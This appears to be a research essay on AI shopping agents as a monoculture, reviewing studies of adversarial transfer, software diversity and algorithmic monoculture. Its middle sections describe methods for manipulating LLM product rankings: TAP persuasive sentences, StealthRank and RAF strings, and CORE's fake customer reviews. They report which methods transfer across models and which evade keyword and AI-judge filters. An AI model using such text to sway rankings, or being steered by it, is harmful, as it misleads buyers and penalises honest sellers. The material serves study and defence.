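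The effect on buyers depends largely on what sellers copy. Agents will have better information if every seller adds exact sizes and typical uses. But if every seller claims 30 hours of battery life, agents can't use the claim to compare products, and an honest seller with a good battery will lose its advantage. Bagga and colleagues leave open whether listings would become more informative or less. Their fifteen sets of instructions converged on one pattern, which suggests that listings would at least become more alike. Bevendorff's team found a similar change in search results, where pages became more repetitive over a year.

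Wen's experiment used only one misleading page at a time, so it doesn't directly show what happens when several sellers mislead an agent at once. The best defence depended on comparing the misleading page with honest ones. With more misleading pages, the agent would have fewer reliable ones for comparison, and the defence might work less well.

### From rankings to sales

These experiments measured gains in ranking position or in the share of simulated choices, not in real purchases.

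It is difficult to estimate sales from a change in rank. An agent that orders only its first choice won't buy any more of a shirt that rewriting moves from eighth to seventh, but it will buy the shirt whenever rewriting moves it from second to first. An average gain of half a place could include many moves of the first kind or a few of the second. Bagga's averages therefore don't give the change in purchases, which is required for the seller's formula.

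Sales could also rise less than rankings do because buyers can react after a purchase. Someone whose headphones die after 20 hours can return them and leave a bad review, which the agent may read before the next purchase. OpenAI can also ban the seller. A false claim is therefore riskier for a company that wants to keep selling the same headphones than for one that can reappear under another name.

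The experiments also start after retrieval. Bagga, Wen and Puerto's teams fixed the candidates in advance, and Kong's team told the agents which pages or which brand's site to visit. On an open market, an agent has to find a rewritten listing before the wording can affect its choice. With GPT-4o mini, Puerto and colleagues found that moving a retail product to the top of the model's input raised its rank by 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as the best rewriting did. Position affects newer models less, so the difference may now be smaller.

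Most of the tests gave a bare model a list of text, and none of them included Muse. The photographs, discounts and customer reviews on store pages could make a rewritten description matter less, as could the information Muse has about its user, but store pages also give the seller more ways to mislead.

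## Does text that sways one agent sway the others?

A rewritten listing may sway a buying agent because the text would sway any agent, or because of a quirk in that agent's base model. If the text would sway any agent, shoppers gain little protection by using rival agents. Researchers have studied this kind of transfer between models since 2013, starting with images.

### Pictures that several models misread

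Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that an image-recognition model labelled correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would switch the label to one they had chosen. In one test, they got the model to label every picture in a set an ostrich. The average change was less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

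Many pictures altered to mislead one model also misled models with a different number of layers, and even models trained on entirely different pictures.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that handwritten digits altered to mislead one model can also mislead a very different kind of model. A decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions, misread 87% of the digits altered to mislead logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without seeing how these worked. They sent each one 800 queries, trained their own model to imitate its answers, and altered inputs to mislead the imitation. Amazon's classifier got 96% of these inputs wrong, and Google's got 89% wrong. A seller could likewise refine its text on a stand-in for a shopping agent.

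A seller needs the agent to pick one particular product, which is harder than causing just any mistake. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2017) found that attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label seldom transferred between image models. Tuning each image to mislead several models at once made these attacks transfer much better.

There are two main explanations for transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposes that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories, so a change that pushes a picture across one model's boundary will often push it across another's. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that models rely on patterns that help predict the right label but are easy to disturb and mean nothing to people. Models trained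 on similar data learn many of the same patterns.

Listings may contain patterns like these. If good products tend to have listings that answer common questions, several models could learn to favour such listings, and any seller can add the answers. But the early experiments used small models that classified images, so they don't show how much the influence of text will transfer between today's agents.

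### When transfer fails

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested images altered to elicit harmful replies on more than 40 models that read both pictures and text. The images worked on every model the researchers had tuned them to, even when they tuned one image to eight models at once. They had little or no effect on other models unless those were nearly identical to the ones used for tuning, and even then, further training of the target model weakened the effect.

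Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. An attacker can change a model's input, which other models also read, or its internal values, which each model arranges in its own way. They consider two networks that always give the same output for the same input, but whose internal values are randomly rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. If an attacker tunes a change to the first network's internal values and applies it to the second, the average size of the effect, as a share of the original, is roughly:

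**√(2 ÷ (π × number of internal values))**

With 4,096 values, this is about 1%, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

The models share text as an input, but Gupta and colleagues argue that in many of them a picture acts more like a change to internal values, because a separate component converts it before the language model uses it. When the researchers tuned text to pairs of such models and tried it on 14 others, its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

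Listings are mostly text, so wording that sways one agent could sway others, though not always. Invisible changes to a product photograph are less likely to work on more than one agent.

### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each agent that a seller might tune its text for and a column for each agent that might read the text. The example below has three imaginary agents, and the percentages in the headings are their shares of purchases.

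| Text tuned to | Agent A (50%) | Agent B (30%) | Agent C (20%) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 58% |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Agent C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 23% |

The second row shows that text tuned to B shifts A's choices 70% as much as it shifts B's. Reach is the sum of each agent's transfer multiplied by its share, so text tuned to B has a reach of 0.7 × 50% + 1 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 67%.

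Text tuned to A has little effect on B, but text tuned to B has a larger effect on A. A seller would therefore do better to tune its text to B, even though A has more users. The effective number of targets is about 1.9, compared with 2.6 if nothing transferred. Only C is close to being a separate target.

Szegedy and colleagues found an asymmetry between two digit-recognition models that differed only in one training setting. Pictures altered to mislead the first model misled the second 87% of the time, but pictures altered to mislead the second misled the first only 12% of the time. The gap arose partly because the changes tuned to the first model were larger.

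An entry can also be above 1 if the text works better on the second agent, or negative if it puts that agent off.

### Fifteen methods and four models

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of changing a listing, using 729 targets, nearly all of them products. (It is unrelated to GEO-bench, a set of search queries that Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2024.) Four language models ranked lists of seven to ten items in ten shuffled orders.

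Three of the methods use the inner workings of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to build a short string of text that should raise a product's rank. Two others ask an AI model for persuasive sentences to add to the product's description, and one of them, TAP, tests its sentences on the ranking model and keeps improving the best ones. The remaining ten rewrite the whole description in a set style without using the ranking model.

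The table gives the average gain for some of these methods, where 1 means a move from last place to first. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is about one place.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, tuned on Llama | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 |
| Several rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 |
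| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.048 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| Persuasive sentences, no testing | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| StealthRank string | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| RAF string | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

The methods ranked in nearly the same order on every language model. The correlation between the orders on any two models was 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 means identical. A seller could therefore find the most effective method by testing on a free model.

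The gains varied much more in size. Combining several styles gained 3.4 times as much on Mistral 7B as on GPT-4o mini. No method gained more than 0.1, or about one place in ten, on GPT-4o mini.

TAP's gains on Qwen, Mistral and GPT-4o mini were about 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5 times its gain on Llama. These ratios may be too high for real agents, because all four models had the same ranking instructions that TAP had used in its tests. The ten rewriting styles were not developed using those instructions, yet any style that worked on one model worked on all four.

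Nimase and colleagues also tried a cross-encoder, a different type of ranking model that scores each product against the request separately instead of comparing the whole list. It ordered the methods quite differently from the language models, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.59. Added quotations raised products on all four language models but lowered them on the cross-encoder. An agent that ranks products in a different way may therefore add more variety than one that runs on another language model, although TAP's sentences worked on the cross-encoder too, and the difference doesn't mean that it ranks products better.

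### Strings that stop working when the prompt changes

The strings gained almost nothing on the other models, but they had also gained little on Llama, the model they were built for, so this isn't a good test of whether they transfer between models. The benchmark gave the ranking model different instructions from the ones used to tune each string.

The measured effect of a string can depend heavily on how it is tested. When Nimase and colleagues scored one set of StealthRank strings with StealthRank's own evaluation program, the average gain was 0.25. With the benchmark's program, the same strings gained 0.05 on the same model. The two programs differed in prompt format, the wording of the request and the number of product orders, and the researchers didn't test which difference mattered most. A string that sways one agent might therefore not sway another that has the same base model but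 different instructions.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, had found much stronger effects for RAF, their method for building strings that read more like normal language. They tuned strings on Llama 3.1 8B for a list of cameras, then tried them on other models. With ten products and no tampering, the average rank would be 5.5. The strings improved this to 3.4 on Llama, 3.5 on Mistral 7B, 3.9 on DeepSeek 7B and 3.3 on Vicuna 7B. The improvement on the other three small open models was about 0.7 to 1.0 times the improvement on Llama.

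On GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model, the average rank was 5.76, compared with 5.95 for StealthRank. Both figures are worse than 5.5, so the test provides no evidence that either method worked on GPT-5.1. Xing and colleagues describe the 5.76 as partial transfer because StealthRank did slightly worse.

A seller who tunes a string of text on an open model therefore can't count on it to work on a leading commercial agent. Even if it works on one, it may stop working when the company changes that agent's instructions.

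### Do filters catch the text that transfers?

Nimase and colleagues tested several filters, including a list of promotional words and phrases such as "best" and "top choice", and an AI judge that looked for text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The keyword list flagged about 6% of the unaltered descriptions, and they set the judge to flag the same share. The table shows the average gain on Llama that remained after the flagged changes were removed.

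| Method | No filter | AI judge | Keyword list | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, sentences by Qwen | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| TAP, sentences by Llama | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Several styles combined | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| StealthRank string | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

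The judge removed all of StealthRank's gain but missed 90% of the rewrites that used an authoritative tone. The keyword list caught many of the combined rewrites but few of those that added statistics. Using both filters worked better, although together they flagged about 10% of the original descriptions. Even with both filters, TAP kept almost half its gain when Qwen wrote the sentences.

A filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, would catch only the strings. Their perplexity was 1.6 to 9 times that of the original descriptions, while persuasive text had lower perplexity than the originals. So the filters work best on the strings, which gained little on any of the models, and let through much of the persuasive text that works on several models.

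The filters could do worse in a real market because sellers would try to evade the judge, which no method in the benchmark did. Settings that suit one catalogue can also fail on another. When the researchers set the judge to flag 5% of original descriptions across four datasets, it flagged 43% of those in the fifth. An agent that demoted every flagged listing would then penalize many honest sellers.

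### Tests on newer models

The models in GEO-BENCH are small or old, but two studies of CORE, the method that did best in the live-web test, included stronger models.

In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), researchers used CORE to tune text on GPT-4o, then gave it unchanged to Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The text that did best on the other models imitated a customer review. One example claimed that an air fryer had beaten several rivals after six months of testing.

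Reviews tuned to GPT-4o put a home or kitchen product first 79% of the time on that model, 68% on Gemini and Claude, and 58% on Grok. Tuning a review directly to each of the other models raised the rate to between 79% and 84%. A seller who tuned a review only to GPT-4o therefore kept most of the effect on the other models.

CORE also produced nonsense strings, which put products first 33% of the time on GPT-4o and 28% to 31% on the other models. Their success rate fell less than that of the reviews when they were moved to another model, but it started much lower. These results conflict with the weak results for strings in GEO-BENCH. The two tests used different methods and prompts, which may explain the gap, but no one has tested CORE's strings under GEO-BENCH's conditions.

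Kong and colleagues ran the live-web test in November 2026. They tuned CORE's text with GPT-4o and, in the final rounds, with rankings from ChatGPT. The last column in the table shows each model's increase above the 17% expected by chance, divided by ChatGPT's increase.

| Model | CORE's version came first | Transfer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 76% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% | 1.1 |
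| Grok | 68% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 | 66% | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56% | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3% | −0.2 |

Five models from five companies favoured the same text, so they were almost a single target for this method. The text had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 received the text directly instead of opening web pages, but so did DeepSeek and Kimi, which both preferred CORE's version. Claude 4 usually put CORE's reviews first in the earlier study, so a developer may be able to make a new model resist text that worked on an old one, although the tests also differed in other ways.

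The models agreed less about individual brands. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each preferred CORE's version about 70% of the time, so any two would choose the same version for roughly half the brands even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The pairs agreed on 49% to 66% of brands. A seller with hundreds of products could therefore expect similar overall results from all three assistants, but a seller with one product might succeed on one assistant and fail on another.

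These transfer figures are rough because the order of the pages also affected the results. With equal prices, CORE's version came first for 83% of brands on Gemini when the order was random, but for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. Kong and colleagues don't explain why both fixed orders gave such low figures.

### Which rival agents are one target?

Persuasive, readable text that sways one company's agent often sways its rivals' agents too. In most of these tests, such text kept at least half its effect on another model, far above the transfer of 0.11 at which an attack on ten separate agents broke even. Bagga's optimized instructions also helped on two models that the optimizer hadn't used. If transfer between all the agents in Forter's late-November figures were 0.8, their effective number of targets would be only about 1.15. But more than half of the orders in those figures came through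 Muse, which none of these studies tested.

A trick is less likely to carry over from one agent to its rivals when it depends on the details of a model or its instructions. Examples include some nonsense strings and invisible changes to images. Tricks that exploit position bias are another example, since the models in ACES favoured different columns of the page. CORE's text carried over less well to Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a different reason, which is that the model ranked that style of writing low.

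Agents that would respond to a text in the same way can also differ in whether they retrieve it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, reports that commercial AI search engines cite different sources, and that there is little evidence that honest rewriting makes a page lastingly easier to find on several engines.

Even if each agent has to be attacked separately, buyers may have little protection if each attack is cheap. Tuning one product's text with CORE cost between 1 and 6 cents in model fees, depending on the model. That is far below the $100,000 in the earlier example, though it excludes the cost of developing the method.

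Different agents offer more protection when they respond to the same text in opposite ways. A store that used CORE's version on its public pages would gain with ChatGPT and lose with Claude. None of the six versions came first most often with both agents.

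## What has computer security learned from software monocultures?

Since the 1990s, computer security researchers have debated whether people are safer when their computers run different software. They often compare computers to crops, where one of the costliest monoculture failures was the American corn blight of 1970.

Seed companies producing hybrid corn had to pay workers to pull the tassels off some plants by hand so that those plants couldn't pollinate themselves. From the early 1960s many companies avoided this cost by using Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that leaves a plant without working pollen. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85% to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 carried it. Nobody knew when the companies adopted the trait that it also made corn unusually vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The outbreak began in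 the southeastern states in late February and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August.

The harvest was about 15% below the forecast, partly because of drought. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1.0 billion. The loss was much smaller than the share of corn with the weakness because the fungus also needs warm, damp weather. In 1971 the fungus was present earlier in the year, but a cool, dry summer limited it and farmers had record yields.

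*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the usual view that breeders made a catastrophic mistake, and describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology. But it agrees that the trait's prevalence was a cause. Farmers could buy hybrids from different companies and still plant corn with the same weakness, much as shoppers can choose different agents that run on the same base model.

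### From crops to computers

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that identical copies of a program are cheap to distribute and maintain, but an attack developed on one computer will probably work on thousands of others. If attackers had to tailor each attack to a particular machine, only machines with very valuable information would be worth the effort.

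The argument became political six years later, when seven security specialists warned in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's dominance endangered national security. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They were most worried about cascade failure, in which each compromised computer attacks others. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw. The specialists proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or critical industry. Geer's employer, the consulting company @Stake, dismissed him the day after the report came out, according to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003).

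Critics doubted that the computers were so alike. Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, questioned what "essentially the same software" means when people run different versions and settings. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven specialists, later accepted much of this. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, notes that the Storm worm, a program that spread between computers, infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Many of the others had updated antivirus software or were on protected networks.

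Variety also takes more money and effort. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Aucsmith points out that airlines standardize their aircraft to save money, rather than flying as many types as possible to guard against a design fault in one. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, considers a defender who protects one resource with two different systems. Running both takes the defender slightly more than twice the effort of running one, while the attacker needs slightly less than twice the effort because the systems share some flaws.

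There were also few systems to choose from. Bradner (2004) accepted that ten unrelated operating systems would limit an attack to about 10% of an organization's machines, but thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three. Schneier similarly wrote that "two is little better than one", and added that a second system can even make a network less secure, since an attacker can enter through whichever is weaker.

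### Why a misleading listing isn't an epidemic

Geer and colleagues were mostly concerned with attacks that spread. An infection grows if each case causes more than one new case and dies out if each causes fewer than one. This is the epidemic threshold. *Microbial Primer* gives the share of a population that must be immune for an infection to die out, in simple models, as

**immune share needed = 1 − 1 ÷ R₀**

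R₀ is the number of new cases that one case causes when everyone is susceptible. If R₀ is 3, the infection dies out once two-thirds of the population are immune, even though the other third could still catch it.

Geer applied this idea to computers in a 2004 USENIX debate. Evidence from real viruses also gives it some support. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold.

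The threshold makes variety very effective against a worm. Suppose a worm with an R₀ of 3 can infect only one of several equally common operating systems, and that a computer becomes immune once someone has cleaned it. In the simplest model, the share of vulnerable computers that ever catch the worm, z, satisfies

**z = 1 − e^(−R × z)**

where R is the number of new infections per case at the start. The table compares the worm with a listing that misleads one of several equally used buying agents and doesn't transfer to the others.

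| Number of systems or agents | New infections per case at the start | Computers the worm eventually infects | Buyers the listing reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | Almost none | 25% |

A second operating system cuts the worm's reach by more than two-thirds, and four systems stop it almost completely. The listing has no such threshold because each agent reads it directly from the seller rather than getting it from another agent. Splitting the market in half therefore only halves the number of buyers the listing reaches.

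Limits on market share from computer security therefore don't apply to buying agents. Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* cites research by Sean Gorman in which the danger rose sharply once one platform reached 43% of the communicating computers. In late November, Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network, which is above both this figure and the proposed 50% cap. But cutting Muse's share to 40% would reduce a seller's reach by only about a quarter. Even among worms, the 50% cap stops only those with an R₀ below 2 in the simple model.

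A seller faces a different threshold, the point at which an attack pays for itself. *Risks of Monoculture* makes the related point that someone attacking computers can choose the largest target, while a disease finds its victims at random. The comparison with disease may therefore understate the danger of a monoculture.

A purchase by a misled agent could still influence later buyers indirectly. The product may gain reviews, and all three models in the main ACES tests favoured products with more reviews. Using agents with different base models wouldn't stop this, because all the agents would see the same review count.

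### Which attacks does variety stop?

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, held a workshop on the risks. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separates three classes of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker exploits | If all the systems are alike | If the systems vary |
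|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the computer | Safer, because experts can check one setup carefully | Riskier, because at least one machine probably has a mistake |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Riskier, because one flaw exposes every machine | Safer, because one flaw exposes only some machines |
| Trust | The trust that machines in a network place in each other | Fewer kinds of weakness to enter through | Riskier, because the attacker can enter through any weak machine and move on |

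The participants believed that most attacks exploited configuration mistakes, though they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead and then defend against technology attacks by automatically making small changes to each copy of the software. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls this combination "a very sensible defense".

Geer's arithmetic shows how serious trust attacks can be. If one infected computer is enough to bring down a company with 5,000 machines, the company has a 50% chance of failure when each machine's risk of infection is only 1 in 7,200. Running a variety of software adds ways for that first infection to happen.

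The quality of each system matters too. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) simulated attacks on whole networks and found that variety doesn't always improve security, largely because some of the alternative programs may be poorly made. For example, a company becomes less secure if it replaces half its sound software with programs full of vulnerabilities.

Different programs can also share a standard. According to the workshop report, web standards are a kind of monoculture, and using different programs doesn't fix a flaw in the standard they follow. Likewise, if a product feed lets a seller state a battery life without proof, every buying agent that reads the feed receives the unproven claim.

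### Programs that fail together

Engineers have also used variety to guard against ordinary errors. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions receive the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are unrelated, they should fail together once in a million runs.

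John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

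Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been unrelated, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs with shared failures.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching can't easily explain the result. Some of the errors were in the geometry. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would have done little to prevent such shared failures.

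As with the leaderboard questions that language models answered, failures coincide partly because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose we know, for each input, the chance that a newly written program will get it wrong. For two programs written separately, the chance of failing on the same random input is then

**chance both fail = (average chance of failure)² + variance of the chance across inputs**

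If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and the usual calculation is correct. Suppose instead that one input in 1,000 is hard, that each of two programs has a 50% chance of failing on it, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 2,000 runs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 4 million runs, but they fail together once in 4,000.

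Taking a majority vote among three programs doesn't help in this example. On a hard input, at least two of the three are wrong half the time, so the vote fails as often as a single program. It would fail more often than a single program if each program had more than a 50% chance of failing on the hard inputs.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they didn't conclude that N-version programming never works. Having different versions still gave some protection. None of the million inputs made more than 8 of the 27 versions fail, while a flaw in a single shared program would have affected everyone.

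The 30% figure is more relevant to a seller. Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, but a seller can search for the listing that misleads the most agents and use only that one. If 27 equally used buying agents failed in the same pattern, the seller could reach about 30% of buyers, the same share as by misleading one of 3.4 equally used, completely separate agents. A targeted search might also find a worse input than a million random tests did.

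Writing extra versions used to be expensive, which limited the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because AI has made programs much cheaper to write. The old problem may return, since language models also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Making copies differ automatically

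A computer can also create variety by itself. Forrest and colleagues proposed randomizing every detail that doesn't need to be the same on all machines. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the differences, but an attack that relied on those details would fail.

One such attack is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for input and fails to check the input's length. An attacker sends input that is too long, and the excess overwrites nearby memory, including the address of the instruction the program should run next. The attacker replaces that address with the location of malicious code. To do this, the attacker must know how far the address is from the start of the input and where the malicious code is.

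Forrest and colleagues changed a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of unused space to larger blocks of memory. Each compiled copy then had a different layout. In their tests, the change stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program and hardly affected speed. The malicious code itself remained in a predictable place, so they suggested randomizing that location as well.

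In 2006, Microsoft announced a similar defence for Windows Vista, which randomized where parts of the operating system sat in memory (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Microsoft could therefore sell everyone the same product while making each copy look slightly different to an attacker.

The protection depends partly on luck. Suppose a program can sit at any of 256 positions in memory. An attacker who guesses one position and attacks a million computers will take over about 3,900 of them and may crash most of the others. That is far better than losing all million, but for an air traffic controller, a crash can be almost as bad as a takeover. The crash record a computer saves can also reveal the memory layout to the attacker.

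*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, proposes another approach, which needs no secret layout. A computer runs several altered copies of a program on the same input and checks for differences in their behaviour. The designers alter the copies so that an input that takes over one should fail on another. This avoids the weakness in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which left variety to chance.

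### Harm without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. The update made Falcon try to read a 21st value when it had received only 20, which crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines failed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

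CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the affected computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The shared weakness was security software that companies had installed to protect themselves. Macs and Linux computers were unaffected.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a comparable failure on 18 November 2025. A database change doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare's systems copied the file across its network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that read it. Users of many services, including ChatGPT and X, saw error messages. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack.

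An update to a buying agent could likewise harm many shoppers without any manipulation by a seller. For example, it might make the agent misread sizes, so that everyone who used it to buy a shirt ordered the wrong size. Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage.

An operator that can repair every copy of its agent at once can spread a new flaw just as quickly, which complicates the argument that one large operator can defend everyone. Agents from different companies may also fail together if they depend on the same supplier, as ChatGPT and X did.

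### How well does the comparison fit buying agents?

The table sets out where experience with software applies.

| Point of comparison | Software | Buying agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, many victims | One attack works on many copies | One listing can sway many users' agents | Yes |
| Larger targets attract more effort | Attackers can reuse an attack widely | Sellers can reuse a trick on every purchase | Yes |
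| Hidden shared parts | Different programs use the same standard | Different agents use the same base model or feed | Yes |
| Differences between copies | Networks, settings and versions vary | Requests vary, but the maker controls the model | Partly |
| Random changes to each copy | Disrupt attacks that need exact details | May disrupt some strings, but not plain persuasion | Partly |
| Spread between victims | A worm moves from computer to computer | Each agent reads the listing separately | No |
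| One weak system endangers others | An attacker can move through a network | A misled agent harms mainly its own user | No |

Copies of a buying agent may be more alike than Windows computers ever were. Windows users install updates at different times, and the Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for six months earlier. The maker of a hosted agent can update it for everyone, which leaves fewer users with an old flaw but also removes the accidental variety that helped contain the Storm worm.

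A company with two operating systems gives an attacker two ways into the same network. This argument against variety mostly doesn't apply to shopping, because a seller who misleads one shopper's agent doesn't gain control of the different agent a neighbour uses. Shoppers also need only one agent each, so unlike Cowan's defender, they don't have to pay for two.

Randomly varying each copy of an agent probably helps less than randomly varying each copy of a program. A buffer overflow attack depends on a memory layout that honest users never need to know, so a computer can randomize the layout without affecting them. Varying an agent's instructions might disrupt nonsense strings designed to manipulate it, which can stop working when the prompt changes, and shuffling the order of products would spread out the effects of position bias. But a false claim about battery life influences the agent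 through its meaning, just as a true claim does. Any change that makes the agent ignore the false claim without checking it will also make it ignore the true one.

Flaws in agents can also be harder to fix and to notice. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by making the program check the length of its input, because no honest user needs to overwrite the program's memory. An agent's maker has no equally clear rule for separating persuasive text from useful text. Shoppers may also never find out that their agent bought the second-best television, whereas a computer crash is obvious at once.

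## Are many different agents better for buyers than one good agent?

Variety has a drawback if some agents are worse than others. A shopper who doesn't use the most accurate agent may end up with a worse television, even if no seller tries to manipulate the market. Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly in hiring, where firms choose among applicants much as buying agents choose among products.

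In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that sharing one ranking can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Under certain conditions, some algorithm will be accurate enough for both firms to choose it, even though they would hire better people on average if both kept their recruiters.

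### Two shoppers and three laptops

Suppose a shop has three used laptops at the same price, and two shoppers each want one. Laptop A is worth $100 more than its price, B is worth $50 more, and C is worth exactly its price. Neither shopper knows which is which, so each buys the laptop their agent ranks highest among those left.

One formula that Kleinberg and Raghavan use for imperfect rankings is the Mallows model:

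**chance of a ranking = 1 ÷ (Z × φ^d)**

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the agent's accuracy, and Z makes the chances add up to 1. If φ is 1, the agent ranks at random. Suppose each shopper's own agent has an accuracy of 2, these agents' errors are unrelated, and a shared agent has an accuracy of 2.2. A shopper's own agent then puts laptop A first 57% of the time, and the shared agent 60%.

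The table shows a shopper's average gain, counting both the times they go first and the times they go second.

| This shopper uses | Other shopper uses their own agent | Other shopper uses the shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Their own agent | $62.07 | $61.35 |
| The shared agent | $64.08 | $61.94 |

Each shopper does better with the shared agent, whichever agent the other shopper uses. But if both use it, each gains $61.94, 13 cents less than if both had kept their own agents.

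The loss arises because the second shopper has to take the next laptop on the same list. If the shared agent wrongly ranks laptop A last, both shoppers miss it, whereas two separate agents give them two chances to spot it. Laptop A goes unsold 12.4% of the time with the shared agent and 11.6% of the time with separate, less accurate agents.

The shoppers' average gain is highest, at $62.71, when they use different agents. That arrangement doesn't last, because the shopper with the less accurate agent gains by switching.

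### What the result depends on

The example assumes that both shoppers value the laptops equally, that only one of them can have each laptop, and that their own agents make unrelated errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan also need two conditions on the rankings, which the Mallows model always meets:

- **First choices are worth having.** When two independent rankings disagree about the best item, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second.
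- **A weaker rival is better.** The buyer who goes second gets a better item, on average, if the first buyer used a less accurate ranking.

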